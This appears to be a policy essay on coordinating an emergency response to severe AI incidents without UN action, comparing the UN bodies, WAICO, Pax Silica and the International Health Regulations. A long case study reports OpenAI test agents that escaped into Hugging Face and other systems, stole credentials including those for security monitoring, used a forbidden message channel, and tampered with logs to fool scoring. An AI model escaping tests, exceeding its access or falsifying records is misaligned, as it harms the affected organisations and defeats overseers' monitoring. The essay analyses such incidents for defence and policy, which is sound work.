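# Coordinating an emergency response to a severe AI incident without United Nations action

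## What a severe AI incident is and who would have to respond

A severe AI incident is an event in which the misuse, malfunction or uncontrolled action of an AI system causes or threatens grave harm and calls for an urgent response. Many such incidents would cross borders almost at once. A model trained in California may run in a data centre in Ireland, serve a customer in Brazil and cause harm in Japan, and no government has authority in all four places. The United Nations, the obvious body to coordinate a response, has no agency for AI emergencies, and the United States and China, which together hold most of the world's AI computing power, can each veto binding action by its Security Council. Governments, AI developers and data centre operators would therefore have to organise much of the response among themselves, within hours or days.

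### Incidents, emergencies and crises

An *incident*, in the broad sense, is any event in which an AI system contributes to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definitions many governments use, counts as harm any injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. Most incidents are small. For example, a chatbot gives bad advice about a medicine, someone complains, and the developer corrects it.

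An incident becomes an *emergency* when the harm is spreading or about to begin and delay makes it worse. A *crisis* is an emergency that the people responsible for handling it can no longer control, so ministers have to make decisions with poor information and the country may need outside help. If a data-centre operator shuts down a runaway program in ten minutes, the incident is an emergency but not a crisis. *Escalation* is the decision to move an incident from company or national handling to international coordination. Ideally, this happens well before a crisis.

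Severe incidents also differ by cause, the most familiar being deliberate misuse. In late 2026 attackers struck the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Investigators were still at work, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If Burnham is right, the case is typical in that officials inferred the use of AI from the attack itself, without having seen the system behind it.

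Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside anyone's effective control and that control is hard to regain. It is most likely to happen with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, often for hours and without step-by-step direction. In a mild case that has already occurred, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before defenders contained it (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A more capable agent might have been harder to stop. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the length of the software tasks such agents can manage doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control lag behind.

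The remaining kind is a failure that cascades through connected systems. The best illustration is a non-AI failure on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. A failure in a popular AI model could spread in the same way, since hospitals, banks and software firms may all depend on it. Switching the model off could cause similar disruption, which is one reason why stopping a system is a harder decision than it sounds.

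The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, similarly divides risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Xiao recommends the report as an agenda for talks between China and the United States. Its systemic risks include slow changes, such as the effect of AI on employment, that do not require an emergency line. In the first hours of an incident, responders may be unable to tell one cause from another. If a bank's payments stop, the bank does not know whether the cause is a criminal, a runaway agent or a bad update, so the first measures have to make sense in all these cases.

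### Who can see the system and who can switch it off

Whatever the cause of an incident, the response needs someone who can see what the system is doing and someone who can stop it, and these are seldom the same people. The table shows the usual position of six kinds of actor, though contracts and national laws create many exceptions.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can switch off | What stays out of reach |
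|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (trains the most capable general-purpose models) | Requests, outputs and accounts on its own service, as far as it keeps records; logs of its own agents | Single accounts, or a whole model on its own service | Stolen copies; models it has released for download |
| Compute provider (rents out or operates data centres and chips) | Who rents which machines, how much they use, how much traffic they send; seldom the content of the work | A customer's machines, storage and network connection | Other providers' machines and privately owned hardware |
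| Host of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) | Who uploaded a model, and how often users download it | The download page, and any copy that runs on the host's own machines | Every copy that users have already downloaded |
| National government | Intelligence, police findings, whatever companies tell it or the law obliges them to report | Companies and data centres on its territory, where it has the legal power | Systems abroad, without another government's help |
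| AI security institute (a state body that tests advanced models) | Results of its own tests, sometimes on models before release | As a rule nothing; it advises | Live use of a model, unless the developer shares it |
| Computer emergency team (receives reports of security incidents and helps to resolve them) | Victims' reports, samples of malicious code, suspicious network addresses, warnings from sister teams | As a rule nothing; it asks network operators and victims to block or repair | Anything that nobody reports |

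Developers come closest to being able to both see what a model is doing and stop it, but only while the model stays on their own servers. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, can run it. If a thief takes the weights or the developer publishes them, responders have to look for the model in data centres, where the provider can shut it down but may not know which of its thousands of customers is running it.

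Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. The people who understand the most advanced AI systems work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while the state has the power to manage a national crisis. The US government has tried to narrow this gap through voluntary arrangements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order disclaims any licensing power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, has separate agreements with five companies. Officials can use this kind of access to learn what a model is capable of, but not what a particular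 copy is doing during an attack.

In the winter of 2025–26, authorities in several countries responded separately to the misuse of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had found that they could upload photographs of real people and have Grok "undress" them, and it was soon producing thousands of such images an hour, some of minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the reactions. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French police raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. India demanded compliance reports, the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images in the countries where they were illegal and left the function running elsewhere.

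Just Security blames a lack of infrastructure rather than a lack of will, since the main jurisdictions all reacted within days but had no channel for acting together. This is only partly convincing, because the operator was known from the first hour and could have stopped the images everywhere. The American reactions on the list came from a state attorney general and some senators, not from the administration, and better communication between regulators in London, Delhi and Brasília would not have produced an order from Washington. A channel is most useful when the state that can have the system shut down is willing to act and lacks only the facts. Still, the response was piecemeal even for Grok, an easy case that involved a single company and a harm almost everyone condemned.

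### What deadlock at the United Nations means

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state. It could treat an AI incident as a threat to international peace and order states to act. It can also move quickly, and it passed a resolution on the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. But except on procedural questions, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If a model running in Chinese data centres were draining foreign banks, a resolution obliging China to shut it down would need at least China's abstention. If the data centres were in Virginia, the resolution would need at least the United States' abstention. Russia could block either resolution for reasons unrelated to AI. Often states expect a veto and don't put a draft to the vote.

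When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter and, under a 1950 procedure, meet within 24 hours. But it can only recommend measures, which a reluctant company or ministry has no legal obligation to follow.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, records that AI was on the agenda of both bodies in the autumn of 2026. These voting rules did not change. The veto is one obstacle. Another is that governments and companies disagree on what the risks are, which safeguards they require and who should set them, according to the same New York University centre's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In practice, deadlock therefore means that no UN body can make a binding decision in the time the incident allows, because a state objects, the facts are disputed, or no UN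 body is responsible for making one.

The UN's two new AI bodies do not have the authority to direct an emergency response. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit, and it published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, warned that researchers cannot yet rule out a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting alone or by people using one maliciously, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because recommendations would politicise the evidence. That may well be right for a scientific panel, but it leaves somebody else to act on the warning. The panel also observed that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to use it. Annual reports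 are too slow for people who must respond to an incident overnight.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a conference. All 193 member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with companies, academics and civil society, and the United States took part at working level. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by November new co-chairs were preparing a second session. It will take place in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that. Neither body can order a halt, inspect a data centre or run an alarm line. A third forum, the AI for Good Global Commission of the UN's telecommunication agency, does include people who could shut systems down, among them executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but its stated priority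 is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

The UN came closer to an emergency mechanism in March 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning events that hit many countries and several sectors at once. His examples included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The Platform would have been a set of protocols, with no permanent staff or building. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it when a shock was large enough. He would then have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts for a limited period and asked each to commit to helping with the response. The Platform would have had no power to compel anyone. Its value lay in the standing authority, which would have avoided negotiations during a disaster over who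 could call the meeting.

Governments removed that authority from the Pact for the Future before the General Assembly adopted it in September 2024. In the final text, they recognised the need for a better response to complex global shocks and asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen it "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. The words "Emergency Platform" appeared in earlier drafts but not in the final text. A Secretary-General can still telephone heads of government and invite them to a meeting, as he could before 2023. The panel and the Dialogue come from a separate annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact, and their mandates do not include emergency response.

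### Rival groupings and a British plan

States have meanwhile been forming their own groups. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States or any EU member. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, though the leadership was still unsettled when SESEC wrote.

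WAICO's priorities are to build up AI skills and access in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with users, and support the UN. Emergency response is not among them, but the organisation could take it up later. The Council may set up working groups as it sees fit, and in his speech at the Shanghai conference where WAICO debuted, President Xi Jinping urged countries to establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

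Pax Silica, which the US State Department leads, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), though other counts differ by one or two. It covers the AI supply chain, from rare minerals to chips and data centres, and its founding declaration is not binding. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico, and concedes that it has few tangible results. Bean still supports it, arguing that no country can secure the whole chain alone and no other group is better placed to try.

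Pax Silica has come closest to the kind of security that matters here with the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which is meant to counter the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed on five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, but on no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). Officials who meet regularly about data centre security would at least know whom to call in the other countries. They might not call about a runaway model, though, because the declaration deals with protecting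 technology from outsiders.

Britain hopes to bring the camps together through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 Burnham announced that it would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be used for good and kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

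Two of the guardrails, stepping in and reporting quickly, apply directly to emergencies. They are currently only principles, with no deadline for reports and no office to receive them. Britain has prioritised the international agreement over its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so there will be no British law on which to model the Compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

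### The case for acting in small groups, and the case against

A *minilateral* arrangement is cooperation among only the few states or bodies whose participation matters most. For AI, that group is small. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Two governments could therefore reach about 90 per cent of it. A handful of developers train the most capable models, and a group of that size can meet by video call within the hour.

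Small groups are also quicker to set up. Just Security proposes a standing rapid-response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, alongside agreements to notify one another of incidents. Such agreements would need no new treaty body and could begin to work within months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for a world AI agency, took about three and a half years to set up, though it is said to have taken a decade to ratify. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. That is still a long time in AI, and a new agency would have more states to consult than there were in the 1950s.

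At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is the objection in principle to letting a small group of countries respond to an incident. He was talking about who makes the rules for AI in general, though, and stopping a dangerous system in an emergency is arguably a narrower task. How well that distinction answers the objection depends on what the group does. Countries outside it lose little if it passes on warnings and lends engineers, but if it shuts down a model that hospitals in Nairobi or Lima rely on, they suffer the consequences of a decision they had no part in. Outsiders may also hold something the group needs, such as the first victim's records or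 a data centre that the system has moved to.

A further objection is that forming one club leads rivals to form their own. Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, and Bean counts preventing Chinese and Russian dominance of AI among Pax Silica's purposes. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, but neither includes both the United States and China, the two states that matter most, and a club that exists to hold off a rival is poorly placed to ask that rival for help. This seems the more serious objection in an emergency. However fast it acts, a group without China cannot switch off a machine in Guizhou, and one without the United States cannot reach most of the world's advanced chips.

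### The tasks in a response

Whoever takes part, the work falls into roughly the following order, though in a fast-moving incident several tasks will run at once.

1. Find the system responsible and the people who run it.
2. Decide whether the incident needs an international response, as states already do for disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations.
3. Notify the governments and companies that have to act, rival powers included.
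4. Coordinate the technical work.
5. Establish who has the legal power to order a halt.
6. Stop the system, and later decide whether it may restart.
7. Bring help to those who cannot cope alone.

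## Find the system responsible and the people who run it

A company can often stop an attack without knowing who is behind it, by cutting the affected machines off from the network. But the system responsible keeps running, and may attack another target, until someone finds its operator. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, finding the operator took eleven days. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and did not know that they had left the test.

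### Eleven days in July

These dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event | Days since previous step | Days since first intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agents break into a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | – | 0 |
| 11 | Agents reach Hugging Face's own servers | 2 | 2 |
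| 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | 3 | 7 |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer | 1 | 8 |
| 19 | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | The two companies match their findings | 1 | 11 |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 1 | 12 |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report the model family shut down | 2 | 14 |
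| 29 | OpenAI shuts down a further version that it had missed | 6 | 20 |

Hugging Face responded fairly quickly. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which puts the detection at about 11 July. It might have responded even sooner. Several of its security tools had picked up the intrusion, but the alarms did not get enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

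By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, and it had told the police. It did not know which model drove the agents. It listed two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The difference matters to responders because only the host of a commercial model can search its accounts for the culprit. The agents were in fact running on a developer's own unreleased model, which Hugging Face had not listed as a possibility.

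OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, asking whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd use of credentials on an internal server. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and then, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

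OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face login credentials in files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, considers the best detail of the affair to be that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker while trying to help the victim.

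After the operator was found, it still took time to find every copy of the system. OpenAI had the models on its own servers and strong reasons to hurry, but it needed nine days after the match to locate the last running version of the family, which had seen little use. A company searching for a stolen model in other people's data centres would find this much harder.

### What the delay would mean in a worse case

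Hugging Face cut the agents off after four of the eleven days. The other seven did not prolong the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's internal network. If they had gone after a third company instead, its staff would have had to start from scratch, as Hugging Face's did.

In Willison's timeline, the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Eleven days contain about twenty such periods, so a similar group of agents attacking payment companies one after another could compromise about twenty before anyone knew whom to call. This estimate is crude because many targets would hold out longer than Hugging Face did, and agents can also attack several at once.

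The July agents were looking for material that would help them score well on the test, not trying to do damage. A Hugging Face engineer noted that they had run every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that changes nothing (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). With the same access, an agent told to destroy data could have done all its damage on the first day. No realistic search is fast enough to protect the first victim of an incident like that, so the purpose of the search is to protect the others.

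The delay also creates a political risk. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) expects that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In July, five days passed between the news of the attack and the naming of the attacker. Both companies cooperated, OpenAI admitted its involvement within a day of the match, and neither Washington nor Beijing had accused anyone. If the suspect had been foreign, ministers would have had to say something during those five days, probably based on a guess.

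Even careful investigators can guess wrong at first. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account of the outside parties on 30 July, three days after publishing a detailed reconstruction. ExploitGym's maintainers, whose hacking test OpenAI was running, had played no part, and Modal's platform had not been hacked. The agents had come in through a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. These mistakes did little harm, but a comparable mistake about a data centre abroad might have led to sanctions or a retaliatory attack before anyone corrected it.

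### When the operator knows and the victim does not

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but did not know who the attacker was. That same summer, Services Australia, the agency in charge of the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice an attack at all. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal.

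Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent the following days confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

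The warning therefore took 83 days to reach the victim. OpenAI spent up to 54 of those days finding the breach in its own records, and better search tools might have saved many of them. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not yet written to the victim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read internal program files and settings, and that it had found no sign of access to patients' records. But if the agent had left the portal open to others, they could have used it for almost three months.

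The Medicare breach was one of many. Agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, dating back to mid-May. OpenAI chose not to disclose this because it resembled cases it had already shared, and it became public when researchers published their own evidence (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework and published the first six cases under it on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data, followed a month later. OpenAI rated two of the four critical, yet took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

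By 26 September OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have both said that some of their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What would shorten the search

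The two companies found the match by comparing *indicators*, the technical traces an attacker leaves behind, such as server names, accounts and stolen credentials. They did this by accident, three days after they were first in contact. A victim that suspects an AI agent could instead send its list of indicators at once to the security desks of the main developers and compute providers and ask each to search its logs. If Hugging Face had done this on 17 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day, though it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then.

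Such lists can produce false matches. The July agents sent much of their traffic through public services, such as text-sharing sites and screenshot tools, that many innocent people also use, so a single match of that kind is weak evidence. In July, though, the stolen credentials, the storage account and the server name all pointed to the same source, which was unlikely to be a coincidence. Sharing the lists also risks spreading secrets, but companies can compare digital fingerprints of stolen credentials without revealing the credentials. Whoever finds a match should telephone the other side and let them check it before making any accusation.

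When a trail ends at a rented server, investigators may be able to follow it further through the compute provider's billing records. These records would have been of limited help in July because the customers were bystanders. Modal's records would have led to a customer with an unsecured program, and the storage account belonged to someone whose credentials had leaked online. Billing records are more useful when the culprit is the one paying, such as a thief who needs hundreds of advanced chips to run a stolen model.

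Identity checks on everyone who rents a server would be expensive for small providers and dangerous for dissidents who need to stay anonymous. The usual answer is to check only large rentals of AI chips and have the provider hold the records until an investigator makes a lawful request. That seems a reasonable compromise for finding large models, but it would not cover a small rented machine like the one the agents used as their base. In that case, investigators need the machine's logs more than the customer's name.

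AI agents could also be given identifiers, much as cars have number plates. The operator would attach a signed label to each request its agents send, and the website receiving the request could check the signature against a public register to see whom to contact. If someone had been checking its logs, Services Australia could then have traced the strange requests of 19 June to OpenAI the same day.

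Criminals will not label their agents, and a runaway agent may remove its label. The July agents worked through other people's accounts and machines, so most of their requests would have reached Hugging Face without one. If the operator's network equipment adds the label where the agent can't alter it, requests will carry it at least as far as the first machine they reach. The OpenAI server name that turned up in Hugging Face's investigation was an accidental identifier of this kind. Labels could also let websites track what a particular person's agent does. To prevent that, a label can contain only the operator's name and a run number that no one but the operator can connect to a user.

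None of this works without logs. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions because it had kept its own records and recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine at Modal. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse this material because it contained real attack code, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

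An agent may also falsify the record. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that examined the case at OpenAI's request, found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The tampering was meant to fool the test's automatic scoring, but it would also have misled an investigator who relied on those logs. Copying each log entry immediately to storage that the agents cannot write to would protect the record.

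Keeping every log is expensive for a company with billions of runs, and the logs of a public service contain its customers' private conversations. A developer can keep full logs for a few weeks, delete them by default, and preserve the relevant ones when an incident begins. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Publication would help outsiders learn from an incident, but it could also expose stolen passwords and working attack methods. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, and this kind of access provides most of the benefit with less risk. But it depends on the company's goodwill, and OpenAI limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July.

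Even without access, researchers have traced agent activity beyond the German wiki to government sites in Australia and to the University of New Mexico. They also saw signs that agents might still have been active in September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of requests by agents for one campus news page, and it also publicly exposed a user's access key, Fortune (2026) reports.

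As that key shows, outside researchers who publish their evidence may publish someone's password with it. Public traces can also point to the wrong company. Software researchers have long handled similar problems by telling the maker of a faulty product first and publishing after a fixed period. The same practice would suit AI incidents, with a period of days instead of months if the activity is ongoing. The fixed date is important because OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing publicly until the researchers came forward.

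### Warning signs and the thirty-minute rule

The search for the responsible system is quickest if it starts before anyone is harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed indicators to warn that an AI system may be slipping out of control. Developers can already draw on known cases to list such signs. According to The Decoder, a METR report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done.

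OpenAI had several warnings before 9 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected probing of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that an intruder had gained full control of it. They took the server offline and saved its contents, but the leaders in charge did not understand the significance of the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, two days before the break-in at Modal's customer.

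False alarms, the standard objection to warning indicators, are mainly a problem when each alarm is judged alone. A test of hacking skills will naturally set off alarms about hacking, and staff who have to stop work for each one will soon learn to explain them away. The staff on call in June may have reasoned similarly. A model that probes a network during a hacking test is unremarkable, but if its agents are also communicating through a forbidden channel and reaching the internet, the innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. OpenAI had all three facts by 27 June, but they were scattered among different teams. One office that collected such signs would probably have done more good than a more sensitive alarm.

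OpenAI now expects responders who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Previously, a run continued until someone made the case for stopping it. Pausing an internal test by mistake does little harm, because the company loses some computing time and can start again. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

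Thirty minutes is a great improvement on five and a half hours, but an AI system can still do a lot in that time. On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, Hugging Face's records show 7,677 actions, or about 160 every half hour. The 30 minutes are counted only from when the alert reaches a responder, and OpenAI's stated goal allows another 30 minutes for sending notifications after the monitors flag the problem.

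The rule also depends on the monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors used in this review with hindsight from the investigation, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar case. The rule's wording also leaves a gap. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but staff had an explanation for it, so under the new rule they might have classed it as false or not severe and let the test continue.

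OpenAI's rule requires the monitoring when models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in training or tests. It extends to all other work with tools only for the newer Astra-class models. The rule doesn't cover stolen copies, open-weight models or other companies' agents. It is an internal policy that OpenAI can change when it likes, and it doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company. In the Medicare case, the rule would have made little difference once the breach had happened. By the time OpenAI found the breach in its records, there was nothing left to pause. It still had to tell the Australians, which took another 29 days.

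## Decide whether the incident needs an international response

Responders usually have to decide whether to involve other countries before they know what they are dealing with. The system may reach another victim if they wait until they have found the operator, but other governments will soon stop responding if they are called in over every suspicious log entry. Health officials have handled the same problem since 2007 under the International Health Regulations, which specify what a country must report, how quickly, and who may then declare an international emergency.

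The Regulations are a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and they depend on a UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), to administer them. But states do not vote on whether to raise the alarm, so no state can veto it. This makes the procedure worth studying for AI incidents, even though no treaty or agency is ready to apply it to them.

### How the health alarm works

Each state names a focal point, an office that the WHO can reach day and night. When the office learns of an outbreak or a similar event, officials assess it with the chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. They notify the WHO without further assessment of even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, any new subtype of human influenza, or SARS, because the chart classes any such case as unusual and potentially serious. For everything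 else, including outbreaks of unknown cause, officials answer four questions.

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions, even if the cause of the event is unproven or a minister considers it a domestic matter.

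The state has 24 hours to notify WHO, counted from the end of its assessment (WHO, *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*), so a government that wants more time can keep assessing. In Britain, the focal point obtains sign-off from the health department and reports a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. If it strongly suspects a case but has no laboratory result, it may discuss the case with WHO beforehand. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed limiting the assessment itself to 48 hours from when the focal point receives the information, and Russia and Malaysia wanted something similar (proposals compiled in WHO, 2023). The states left this limit out of the amendments they adopted in 2024. An annex imposes a weaker duty by listing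 the ability to assess urgent reports within 48 hours among the capacities every state should have.

The WHO also follows news reports, scientific mailing lists and tips from other countries, and can ask the state concerned to verify them without waiting for a notification. The state must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. If the state declines the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO can pass what it knows to other governments. Until 2024 the wording was that the WHO "may" do so. Under the amended version, it "should" when the size of the risk justifies it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the amended version with the changes marked.

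The WHO's Director-General alone decides whether to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*. He first consults the state where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which is not binding, and then decides. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members opposed it.

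Declaring an international health emergency allows the WHO Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which expire after three months unless he renews them. They are not binding, and he cannot open or close borders. This limited authority is probably why states accepted a declaration they do not control.

### The delay of January 2020

The provision for unofficial reports worked in the case of Wuhan, where the WHO first learned of the outbreak from public sources. On 31 December 2019 its China office found a statement on the website of the city's health commission, and its monitoring system picked up a related report from a disease mailing list. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received details on 3 January.

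The declaration took longer. The Emergency Committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the Regulations offered no level between an emergency and no emergency. Tedros waited until the committee met again on 30 January, then declared the emergency. Over that week, the WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818. Some of that thirteenfold rise came from wider testing, but the disease had also reached 18 countries outside China.

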